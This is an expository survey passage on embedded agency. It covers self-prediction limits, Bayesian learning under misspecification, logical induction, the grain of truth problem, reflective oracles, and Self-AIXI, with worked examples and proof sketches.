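A program that computes a whole universe also has to compute every agent in it, step by step. This is not a problem for AIXI, which has unlimited computing power and is not part of any universe it considers. But a real agent is part of its world, and simulating that world would take far more computing power than the agent has.

### A predictor that leaves itself out

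One might hope that a limited agent could get by with small hypotheses. Soares considers a version of Solomonoff's predictor, much like AIXItl, that uses only programs shorter than l bits which run for at most t steps between one observation and the next. If l is 20 and t is 1,000, there are about a million such programs, and running them all may take a billion steps per turn. The trouble follows quickly:

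- The predictor runs every program on its list, so it takes more than t steps per turn.
- The world that contains the predictor carries out all of those steps, so a program that computes this world also takes more than t steps per turn.
- No program on the list runs for that long. The predictor therefore gives probability zero to every world that computes it, including the real one.

Raising t doesn't help, because the predictor then runs for longer too. Soares concludes that the predictor would give zero probability "to its own existence", which is slightly stronger than the argument supports. The predictor could give a high probability to a short program that describes a room with a warm metal box in it without computing what the box computes, though it would have to give zero probability to any exact account of the box.

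The obstacle is running time rather than length of description. A program can contain its own complete source code, and a short program can specify an enormous universe. Demski and Garrabrant therefore allow that an agent much smaller than its world might know the true physics and starting conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

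Soares's predictor fails because it runs out of time. Philosophers had found another obstacle that would remain even if the predictor were infinitely fast. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes a computer that has been given every law of physics and the exact state of a deterministic universe. It has to predict whether a blue or a red bulb will light at noon, and it announces its prediction at 11:59 by pressing a blue or a red button. A simple circuit detects which button it pressed and lights the bulb of the other color. The computer must be wrong, but an observer outside the universe could be right, because that observer's prediction doesn't affect the bulbs.

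The earliest argument of this type that we found is Karl Popper's, from 1950. According to Takács, Popper held that once a system has information about its predictor, its behaviour depends on the predictor's, so the predictor would have to predict itself. He thought Gödel's incompleteness theorem made this impossible, and concluded that even classical physics is indeterministic. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the laws of a universe can determine what will happen even if nothing inside that universe can predict it.

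Donald MacKay, a British brain researcher, argued in 1960 that a person shown a prediction of their own choice would never be bound to accept it. Reading the prediction changes the brain on which it was based. If the forecaster revises the prediction to allow for this change, reading the new version changes the brain again, and so on without end.

But sometimes the regress ends. Suppose a pollster's announcement that a candidate will get p per cent of the vote sways voters so that the candidate gets 30 + p/2 per cent. A pollster who announces 60 per cent will be right. Wolpert (2007) makes a similar point in a footnote to *Physical limits of inference*, rejecting an earlier claim that no prediction can allow for the effect of someone learning it. Engineers who design adaptive controllers routinely deal with such effects. The bulbs are different because only two announcements are possible,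 and making either one causes it to be false.

Wolpert, a physicist then at NASA, turned the argument into a theorem about anything that predicts, observes or remembers. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. A device is a pair of functions on U. The first, X(u), records how someone has set up the device in history u. The second, Y(u), is the device's answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no, and both answers occur somewhere in U. Let Γ be any feature of the universe with at least two possible values, such as tomorrow's weather. The device infers Γ if, for each value γ, there is a setup x that occurs in at least one history and satisfies

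$$Y(u) = 1 \text{ exactly when } \Gamma(u) = \gamma, \quad \text{for every } u \text{ with } X(u) = x.$$

In other words, for each question "Is it γ?", someone can set up the device so that its answer is guaranteed to be correct. No device can infer its own answer:

- Suppose that a device infers Γ = Y. One of the questions it must be able to answer is whether Y is −1.
- There must then be a setup x such that, in every history with that setup, Y(u) = 1 exactly when Y(u) = −1.
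- At least one history has this setup. If the device's answer in it is 1, the condition requires it to be −1. If the answer is −1, the condition requires it to be 1.
- Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such setup. For every device, then, there is at least one yes-or-no fact that it cannot infer.

A similar proof shows that at most one of two devices can infer the other, provided that any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. If the first device can infer the second, some setup makes $Y_1 = Y_2$. If the second can infer the first, some setup makes $Y_2 = -Y_1$. In a history where both devices have these setups, $Y_1 = -Y_1$, which is impossible.

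Wolpert points out that the result does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of the device. It would apply to a machine more powerful than any computer, and even to one whose program contains the correct answer. He compares the result to Turing's theorem that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

The theorem is general partly because it rules out little. Wolpert also proves that for any single feature of the universe, some device can infer it. A device may be right about everything except a few questions that involve its own answer. These cases matter more for an agent whose forecasts people read and act on than for one that privately predicts Jupiter's orbit.

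### When the truth is not on the list

Soares's predictor can still use Bayes's rule, although every hypothesis on its list is false. What it keeps is a guarantee about its predictions compared with those of its own hypotheses. Let π(h) be the prior weight of hypothesis h, and h(e) the probability that h gives to the whole sequence of evidence e. The agent's probability for e is the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities, so it is at least as large as any single term:

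$$P(e) = \sum_h \pi(h)\,h(e) \;\ge\; \pi(h)\,h(e).$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 P(e) \;\le\; -\log_2 h(e) + \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(h)}.$$

The left side is the agent's total penalty, in bits, for the probabilities it gave to what happened. If a hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million, the agent's penalty can therefore never exceed that hypothesis's penalty by more than about 20 bits, however long the sequence. The derivation doesn't assume that any hypothesis is true. Demski and Garrabrant compare the hypotheses to experts, whom the agent trusts more as they predict better.

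"Embedded Agency" lists what can go wrong when none of an agent's hypotheses is true. The agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may not match actual frequencies, and its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes may be badly wrong. A fair coin can show the first two problems. Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses, equally likely at first, that heads comes up 60 per cent of the time or that it comes up 40 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for one side is ordinary, and it gives odds of about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to one, so the agent is practically certain of a false hypothesis. Sooner or later the other side takes the lead and the agent becomes just as certain of the other false hypothesis, and this switching continues forever.

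On nearly every toss the agent puts the chance of heads close to 60 or 40 per cent, although half the tosses land heads. The guarantee still holds, because the agent is never more than one bit behind the better of its two hypotheses. But over 10,000 tosses it will typically fall about 270 bits behind someone who says 50 per cent each time.

Statisticians had studied this situation for decades under the name of misspecification. In 1966 Robert Berk proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

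$$D(p \,\|\, h) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{h(x)},$$

which is the average extra penalty per observation for using h when the true probabilities are p. The coin agent oscillates because its two hypotheses are equally close. If they were 60 and 45 per cent, it would settle on 45, but its forecasts would still be off by five points. Halbert White showed in 1982 that the standard method of fitting a model also converges on the closest version of a false model, and that the usual formulas for the margin of error are then generally wrong.

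Leonard Savage had raised this problem in decision theory in 1954. Taken literally, his theory requires people to choose a single plan for the rest of their lives, taking every possible state of the world into account, which he called ridiculous. In practice, people use what he called "small worlds". Someone deciding whether to break a sixth egg into a bowl with five good ones considers two states, a good egg and a rotten one, and ignores everything else. Savage could not say in general which small worlds are safe to use.

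AIXI's predictions have the same guarantee relative to every computable predictor, even in a world that no program can compute. But Demski and Garrabrant report that the known optimality results for its actions all assume that the true world is in the hypothesis class. This is not surprising, because the agent can check every prediction against what it sees but never sees what an untried action would have brought. A small agent is worse off still, because if its list contains only weak predictors, it is guaranteed only to predict nearly as well as the best of them.

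### Uncertainty about what follows

A small agent could keep the true world on its list of hypotheses by including a description that it can't fully compute, but it would then be unsure what that hypothesis predicts. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. The logically omniscient Beauty who knew her digit of π in advance had none. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why probability theory requires such omniscience. Every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and a consequence must be at least as probable as whatever implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of every mathematical truth as of 1 + 1 = 2.

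The statistician I. J. Good noticed this problem in 1950. Savage returned to it in 1967, observing that someone betting on a distant digit of π would have to calculate it to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the bet was worth. In the same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that the rules of probability should apply only to implications that a person knows. Under this rule, a person may think A more likely than B before anyone has proved that A implies B.

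Daniel Garber used logical uncertainty in 1983 to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it. A Bayesian who was already certain of the anomaly can't raise the theory's probability by conditioning on it again. Garber answered that physicists had learned that the theory implies the anomaly. He treated "T implies E", where T is the theory and E is the evidence, as a sentence with its own probability. Suppose a physicist gives T a probability of 0.2, and thinks T has a 0.6 chance of implying the anomaly if T is true and a 0.1 chance if T is false. Discovering the implication raises T's probability to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 0.6. Garber only partly relaxed the assumption of logical omniscience, because his reasoner still sees every consequence that follows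 by simple rules for "and", "or" and "not".

In 2004 Haim Gaifman sketched a way for reasoners with limited deductive power to assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic, using a limited set of sentences instead of the whole language.

These proposals allow uncertainty before a proof is found, but mostly leave open what the probabilities should be. Demski and Garrabrant explain why an agent can't solve this by starting with a prior over mathematics and conditioning on each theorem once it is proved. By a consequence of Gödel's theorem, no computable probability distribution is consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich theory. The agent's list of hypotheses therefore again lacks a correct one, and its beliefs swing wildly as theorems come in, much as the coin agent's did.

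### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues replace conditioning with a market. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price $P_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence φ. A share in φ is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so the price serves as a probability. $D_n$ is the set of theorems that a slow deductive process has produced by day n.

A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares each day in the light of past and present prices. Let $T_i(\bar P)$ be its trades on day i, including the cash it pays or receives. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

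$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\bar P)\Big) : n \ge 1,\; W \in PC(D_n) \Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here $PC(D_n)$ contains every assignment of true and false to sentences that fits the published theorems by simple Boolean logic, and W(…) is what the trader's holdings are worth under one such assignment. The trader thus risks a limited amount and can gain without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy takes only polynomial time to compute exploits it. (Polynomial time means that the work on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.)

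For example, a logical inductor can't price "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. Suppose it did, and a trader bought one share every day. If the proof appeared on day 10, the trader would have risked at most five dollars. From then on, each share would certainly be worth a dollar, so the trader would gain 50 cents a day forever.

Their main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one and searches for prices at which the combined trader would make no trades. Such prices exist because strategies must vary continuously with prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. It is then worth buying below 50 cents and worth selling at 50 cents or above. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable, but a continuous trader must pass through a price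 at which it does neither. The pollster found a stable announcement in much the same way, but the computer with two buttons couldn't do this because it had no option between blue and red.

Much else follows from the criterion:

- **Convergence.** Each sentence's price settles down. If it kept swinging, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- **Coherence in the limit.** The final prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.
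- **Provability induction.** If a fast program lists theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$, then $P_n(\varphi_n)$ tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof of this. The inductor comes to expect one of these outputs on input n by day n, perhaps long before anyone could finish running the program.
- **Statistical patterns.** If the digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor comes to give about 10 per cent to the claim that the nth digit is a 7.

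Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, a logical inductor has a guarantee that doesn't depend on any one component having a correct model of everything, which matters for small agents. Each of Solomonoff's hypotheses has to predict every observation, and a deterministic program is excluded forever after one mistake. A trader in a logical inductor can bet on the few sentences it can predict and ignore the rest. The inductor is still slower than any trader it uses, just as Soares's predictor is slower than its programs. This doesn't stop it from reasoning about long computations, even its own, because it can assign probabilities to sentences about them without running them.

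The guarantees hold only in the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't stop a market from being a logical inductor, so its prices could be nonsense for the first million days. None of these theorems therefore guarantees anything about a decision that an embedded agent has an hour to make. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm is impractical and has poor bounds on how fast it learns. It also doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about, which was part of what Savage had asked for.

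### The big world hypothesis

Reinforcement learning researchers reached the problem of small agents by another route. In a 2024 paper, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named the idea the "big world hypothesis". It holds that in many learning problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which can neither perceive the world's full state nor represent the right action for every state. Faster computers don't obviously close the gap, because they are part of the world too.

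They conclude that, in practice, an agent should keep learning instead of looking for one final solution. Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver had shown in 2007 that continued learning can help even if the world's rules never change. Suppose a robot predicts the brightness of its surroundings and can store only one number. Its surroundings alternate between 100 steps of darkness (0) and 100 steps of light (1). The best fixed prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 at every step. A robot that repeats the last brightness it saw is wrong once in every 100 steps, so its average squared error is 0.01. A robot with more memory could do better still by learning the whole pattern, which this one cannot store.

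The robot illustrates how an agent can do well even when the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers. It also shows why an agent that can't store the truth may be wrong to aim for the final, settled belief that Bayesian convergence theorems guarantee.

Experimenters often create a big world by restricting the agent, for instance by giving it a small neural network, but then the agent's relative size depends on an arbitrary setting. Lewandowski and colleagues avoid this by modelling the agent as an automaton that is part of its world, and so smaller than that world whatever its capacity. The limit comes from embedding, as it does in Soares's argument. They don't give an account of logical uncertainty, and their agent learns by adapting its behaviour instead of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims.

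### Earlier statements and new results

Arguments for limits on self-prediction are much older than the safety community's work. MacKay presented his in Venice in September 1958, before the revised version of 1960, according to *Donald MacKay*, a publication list from the cybernetics organisation WOSC. Eleven years before *Embedded Agency*, Wolpert called the earlier versions informal and supplied general proofs. He traced his results to an "embedding property", the fact that a device is part of the universe it makes inferences about. Soares's 2015 argument is the earliest statement found that an inductor with a time limit excludes its own world.

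Statistics textbooks already covered what happens to Bayesian learning when every hypothesis is false. Demski and Garrabrant added the claim that an embedded agent can't avoid this problem by choosing a better model class, because the world contains the agent and is bigger than it.

The new results in logical uncertainty are easier to identify. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Good with recognising the problem and describe their approach as close in spirit to Hacking's. They also cite two methods from 2012, one for learning through betting markets and one by Demski that was already computable and coherent in the limit. They contributed the logical induction criterion, a proof that a computable algorithm meets it, and theorems showing that such an algorithm recognises patterns before anyone has proved the individual cases.

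## Predicting other agents as capable as oneself

An agent can ignore most of a world larger than itself, but it often can't ignore the other agents there. Some of them may reason as well as it does and may be trying to predict it too. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if two programs each run the other's code to predict what it will do, they will loop forever. By the early 1990s, game theorists studying a version of this problem were asking whether players who initially know little about one another can learn to predict one another by playing the same game repeatedly.

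### A grain of truth

Game theorists usually predict a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain more than ε that way. It isn't obvious how players who don't know one another's strategies would reach an equilibrium.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave an answer for players who use Bayes's rule. Each player starts with a probability distribution over the strategies the others might follow, does whatever is best given those beliefs, and updates them after every round. Suppose every player's beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. Then the players learn to predict one another, and for any ε above zero there almost surely comes a time after which their play closely resembles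 an ε-Nash equilibrium.

This small positive probability is the "grain of truth". The condition is stricter than it looks, because each player's actual strategy is a best response to that player's own beliefs, and the other players must have considered that best response possible. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of strategies that the players consider possible. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set $\mathcal{P}$ that also contains the best responses to beliefs about $\mathcal{P}$. $\mathcal{P}$ cannot be the set of all strategies, because that set is uncountable, so no prior can give each of its members positive probability.

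*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Let $\pi_t$ be the strategy of cooperating until round t, or until the opponent defects, and defecting forever after that. Consider the set containing $\pi_t for every t, together with the strategy that never defects first. A player who is fairly sure that the opponent will start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, which is the strategy $\pi_9$. Whatever prior a player has over this set, the best response is also in the set.

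Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, to the set of strategies breaks this property. A player who thinks the opponent may be using tit-for-tat might want to be the first to cooperate again after both have defected, but no strategy in the enlarged set does that.

### Prediction against optimisation

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that the problem is general. He considered "neutral" sets of strategies, which don't favour any particular outcome of the game. Roughly, a neutral set doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats all players alike and all actions alike, and includes every trivial variant of its strategies. For every randomising strategy, it also includes a deterministic one that only takes actions the randomising strategy might take. The strategies that a finite computer program can carry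 out form a neutral set.

His argument is easiest to follow in the game of matching pennies. In each round, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ.

- Take any deterministic strategy s that the matcher might use. The mismatcher has a strategy s′ that always shows the opposite side to s. It is a trivial variant of s, so it is in the neutral set too.
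- Against s′, a matcher who plays s loses every round. Tossing a coin would win half of them.
- So s can be a best response only if the matcher is so sure the mismatcher isn't playing s′ that no run of losses would teach otherwise. In that case, the matcher can't learn to predict every strategy in the set.
- A randomising strategy is a best response only if the deterministic strategies it mixes are best responses as well. If the players can learn to predict every strategy in the set, then no strategy in the set is a best response for the matcher.

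The players must therefore give up either prediction or optimisation within the set. Adding more complicated strategies doesn't help, because the best response becomes more complicated as well.

Nachbar's 1996 draft of the paper gives a small example. Each player gives some weight to three possibilities: the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin every time. Suppose both show heads in round 1. The matcher now thinks that the mismatcher either always shows heads or is tossing a coin, so heads is the best choice from then on. The mismatcher draws the same conclusion about the matcher and switches to tails. In round 2 the matcher sees tails after heads, which under its beliefs only a coin-tosser could have produced, and against a coin-tosser heads is as good as tails. The matcher can therefore keep showing heads and losing every round, certain that the opponent is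 tossing a coin. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003) extended the impossibility result to a broader condition on the diversity of beliefs.

Nachbar's result depends on what the players consider possible. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, did not restrict what the players believe or how they learn, but assumed that neither player knows the other's payoffs. In their example, A and B play matching pennies for snacks. B buys A an ice-cream cone if both show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. A buys B a coke if A shows heads and B tails, and a bag of chips if A shows tails and B heads.

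If B firmly expects heads from A, B will show tails, and if A can predict this, A will show tails as well, contrary to B's expectation. So if both are to predict well, at least one of them has to randomise. But a rational player randomises only when exactly indifferent between the two actions. Suppose that after ten rounds B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if

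$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake}),$$

where u measures how much B likes each outcome. If B's tastes can be any real numbers in some range, the chance that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. The same is true in every round, so someone goes on making bad predictions. Foster and Young prove this for players who plan ahead as well as for short-sighted ones. They add that the players' average behaviour may still approach an equilibrium. An onlooker could then see heads in the expected proportion of rounds while the players keep failing to predict the next move.

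### Two AIXI agents

Hutter listed the grain of truth problem among his open questions in 2009, because AIXI has the same difficulty. Its hypotheses are programs, so it has a grain of truth about an opponent only if some program behaves as the opponent does. Another AIXI is unlikely to meet this condition:

- An AIXI opponent relies on a predictor like Solomonoff's, which learns to predict any sequence that a program can produce.
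- Suppose that some program computed this predictor. Then a contrary program could run it at every step and output whichever symbol the predictor considers less likely.
- The predictor would have to learn to predict the contrary program, since that is a program too. But it never gives more than 1/2 to the symbol that the contrary program outputs, so it never learns.
- Hence no program computes the predictor, and none of AIXI's hypotheses can work out the opponent's moves in the way the opponent does.

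An AIXI may still happen to behave simply. With Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, for instance, it may follow a fixed computable policy forever, and another AIXI could learn to predict that. But in general, nothing guarantees that one AIXI can predict another. Making both agents stronger doesn't help either. An agent with a device for deciding whether ordinary programs halt could predict ordinary programs, but its opponent would no longer be an ordinary program because it would have the same device.

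### An oracle that answers questions about itself

The solution came from a device called a reflective oracle. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) began by objecting that classical game theory requires a list of a game's players and treats them as special objects. In the real world, players are physical things, just as rocks and clouds are, and an agent should be able to treat them as an ordinary part of its environment.

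In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions which may be beyond any program. A reflective oracle O takes a program M and a number p, and answers yes or no to the question "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" The program M may toss coins and may put questions to the same oracle. The oracle has to follow two rules:

$$P(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = \text{yes}, \qquad P(M^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = \text{no}.$$

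Here $M^O$ is M running with access to O. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer yes with any probability.

The oracle could not exist if it were never allowed to randomize its answers. Consider a program L that queries the oracle on whether L outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes. Then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

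- If 1 − q is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes. Then q is 1, and L outputs 1 with probability 0, which is not above 1/2.
- If 1 − q is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer no. Then q is 0, and L outputs 1 with probability 1, which is not below 1/2.
- The only case left is 1 − q = 1/2. The oracle may then answer as it likes, and it answers yes half the time, which makes L output 1 half the time, as required.

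The oracle can randomise between its two answers, unlike the computer that had to announce a blue or a red bulb.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, without running anyone else's code. Let u(0) and u(1) be the expected utilities of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2},$$

which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. It asks the oracle whether E's probability is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes.

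Suppose two such agents play matching pennies, with heads as action 1. Let m be the probability that the matcher shows heads and n the probability that the mismatcher does. For the matcher, heads wins with probability n and tails with probability 1 − n, so the matcher's program E outputs 1 with probability n. For the mismatcher, the corresponding probability is 1 − m. If n were above 1/2, the matcher would always show heads. The mismatcher would then always show tails, so n would be 0, which is a contradiction. A value of n below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, and so does any value of m other than 1/2. Both agents therefore show heads with probability 1/2, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

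Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. The choice of oracle can therefore determine which equilibrium the agents play. For example, if two drivers must each keep left or keep right, some oracles make both keep left and others make both keep right. The drivers avoid a crash because they consult the same oracle, not because they have learned anything about each other.

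### Why a reflective oracle exists

An oracle amounts to a table that lists the probability of answering yes to each question. Each table fixes the output probabilities of all the programs that consult it, and the two rules then determine which answers are permitted. The rules thus map each table to a set of permitted tables. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this map, meaning a table that belongs to its own permitted set.

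For the program L, the permitted answer is a definite yes when q is below 1/2, a definite no when q is above 1/2, and anything in between when q is exactly 1/2. Graphed against q, the permitted answers form a high line, a vertical drop at 1/2, and then a low line. The drop crosses the diagonal, where the permitted answer equals q. If the oracle couldn't randomise, the graph would have a gap in place of the drop and would never meet the diagonal. Fixed-point theorems extend this reasoning to many questions at once, and John Nash used one to show that every finite game has an equilibrium.

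For a finite list of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues derive the oracle directly from Nash's result, assuming that the programs consult it only on questions from the list. They turn each question into a player, whose probability of choosing 1 serves as the oracle's probability of answering yes. The payoffs make 1 the better choice when the program's output probability is above p. A program that repeats a question needs independent answers, so the game also contains copies of each player. Each copy plays a variant of matching pennies against an auxiliary player, which forces the copy to use the same probability as the original. With n questions and at most B oracle calls in any run, the game has n(2B + 1) players.

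The general proof showed that a reflective oracle exists but not how to find one. Leike and colleagues supplied a method, which lists all possible questions and searches through partial oracles. A partial oracle at level k covers only the first k questions and uses only probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. A computer can test one by running the programs in those questions for k steps and checking that no rule has been broken so far. It then extends the partial oracle to level k + 1, and backtracks if no extension passes the test. The search never ends, but each level changes only finitely often, so the answers converge to those of a reflective oracle, which is therefore limit-computable.

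Leike and colleagues also deduce that reflective oracles can't determine, for every program, whether it halts. This is surprising because the oracles answer questions about what programs output, but some of their answers are random and so provide too little information to settle every case.

### AIXI with a reflective oracle

In 2015 Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used reflective oracles to define new versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Leike and colleagues proved a result that the earlier paper had only stated, and with it solved the grain of truth problem for a very large class of environments. The solution has three parts:

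- **The class.** It contains every environment that a coin-tossing program with access to the oracle can compute. Some of these programs get stuck and output nothing. The oracle assigns the missing probability to percepts, so every hypothesis is a complete probability distribution.
- **The beliefs.** The agent's belief about its next percept is the average of all these hypotheses, weighted by how well they have predicted so far. After the oracle has completed it, this average is also an environment in the class.
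- **The actions.** For any environment in the class, a program with access to the oracle can follow an optimal policy. It asks which of two actions is worth more, and the oracle may answer at random if they tie.

A program with the oracle can carry out the agent's whole policy, so an environment that contains another such agent also belongs to the class. Each agent therefore has a grain of truth about the other, even though the two are equally powerful. One drawback of filling in the missing probability is that this agent can no longer represent death as the chance that no percept arrives, as Martin and colleagues found AIXI does.

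A grain of truth isn't enough for good play if the agents don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues show this with two agents who don't know they are playing matching pennies. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever and wins two-thirds of the rounds. The mismatcher always shows heads and wins one-third. Each has a dogmatic prior that favours its own routine, so neither tries anything else. The mismatcher never discovers that it could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads.

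Thompson sampling avoids this. From time to time the agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were certain that environment is the true one. It therefore tries actions that a cautious Bayesian would avoid. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents use Thompson sampling, then for every ε the probability that each one is within ε of its best response tends to 1. The result covers any computable multi-agent environment, including environments that never repeat. It doesn't cover situations that never arise in play, because the agents can't learn what would happen there.

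This was joint work between the two groups. Leike was at the Australian National University, where the Hutter school was based, and Taylor and Fallenstein were at MIRI. The proofs for several agents are in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The oracle came from the safety community, the problem came from game theory, and the class of environments was modelled on AIXI's.

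### Why the impossibility results don't apply

Leike and Taylor returned to the subject with Wyeth and Hutter in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth et al., 2025). This paper found that the 2016 paper had not fully solved the problem as Kalai and Lehrer posed it. The earlier paper had suggested that Bayesian players with a reflective oracle would meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition, but it had not constructed the set of strategies or given a proof. It had also said that the players must know that the others are Bayesian, which isn't necessary.

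The new proof takes $\mathcal{P}$ to be all strategies that a program with the oracle can carry out, and builds a single strategy ζ in $\mathcal{P}$ to represent ignorance about an opponent. For every strategy π in $\mathcal{P}$ there is a constant c > 0 such that

$$\zeta(\text{actions}) \ge c\,\pi(\text{actions})$$

for every sequence of actions, given what the player has observed. A player who expects the opponent to follow ζ therefore gives a grain of truth to everything in $\mathcal{P}$. The best response to this belief is also in $\mathcal{P}$, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to any computable repeated game that the players know.

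This is consistent with Nachbar's result because $\mathcal{P}$ isn't neutral in his sense, as it lacks some of the deterministic strategies that he requires. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that goes through a numbered list of all programs. In round t, it asks the oracle what program t would do and then does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in $\mathcal{P}$ is on that list, and in the corresponding round it takes an action that the contrary strategy never takes. The contrary strategy therefore has no deterministic counterpart in $\mathcal{P}$.

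Foster and Young's argument fails at a different point. It requires exact indifference to have probability zero, which is true when payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range of real numbers. Here the payoffs must be computable. The average strategy ζ also includes programs that fail to halt, and the oracle determines their missing outputs. This gives the oracle enough influence over a player's expectations to make two actions exactly equal in value.

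Both replies are sound, but the second also shows how delicate the result is. The players randomise correctly because they all consult the same oracle, which has balanced their expectations exactly. Foster and Young's theorem still holds for players whose tastes vary continuously and who can predict one another only from past moves. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. They suggest, more speculatively, that the assumption might fit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

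### Self-AIXI

An agent that can predict others of its own kind can also predict itself. In 2023 Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which does this instead of planning. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, and has to search a huge tree of possibilities to find out what that would be. Self-AIXI learns a model ζ of its own behaviour, in the same way that it learns a model ξ of the environment. After history h it chooses

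$$a \in \arg\max_{a} V_\xi^{\zeta}(h, a),$$

where V is the reward it expects if it takes action a now and then behaves as ζ predicts. Engineers do something similar when they train a game-playing program to imitate the results of its own search, so that it needs to search less. Wyeth and colleagues think the model may describe people too, since we make plans without knowing exactly what we will do later.

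For example, suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0.7 or open a door. Behind the door are two levers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the agent knows which is which. AIXI assumes that it will pull the better lever, so it values the door at 1 and opens it. A Self-AIXI that gives itself only a 60 per cent chance of pulling the better lever values the door at 0.6 and takes the sure reward. If it faces the same choice repeatedly, it may never open the door and so never learn that it would have pulled the better lever.

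The 2023 paper gave reasons to expect Self-AIXI's behaviour to approach AIXI's over time, but Wyeth and colleagues say the argument has gaps. It assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those its self-model considers, without constructing a set of policies for which this is true, though reflective oracles provide such a set. The argument also needs the agent to behave reasonably in situations that its own policy never leads to, like the room behind the door, and nobody has shown that it does for any set of policies and environments.

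### Agents that expect others to resemble them

Self-AIXI still has separate models of itself and its environment. Meulemans and colleagues give their agent a single model of both, so the agent can treat its own actions as evidence about other agents and their actions as evidence about itself. This matters when agents have what the researchers call functional similarities, for instance because they are copies of one AI model or have arrived at the same solution to a problem.

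The universal prior favours such similarities because a universe with similar agents takes fewer bits to describe. Suppose the laws of a universe take 1,000 bits and an agent's program takes 5,000. A universe with two unrelated agents then takes 11,000 bits. If both agents run the same program, the description includes it only once, plus perhaps 50 bits to specify where it runs again, for a total of 6,050 bits. The universe with identical agents therefore starts with $2^{4950}$ times the weight of the other. An agent with this prior expects strangers to resemble it until it sees evidence that they don't. This expectation is sensible for copies, but it may take a lot of evidence to correct when an opponent has a different history.

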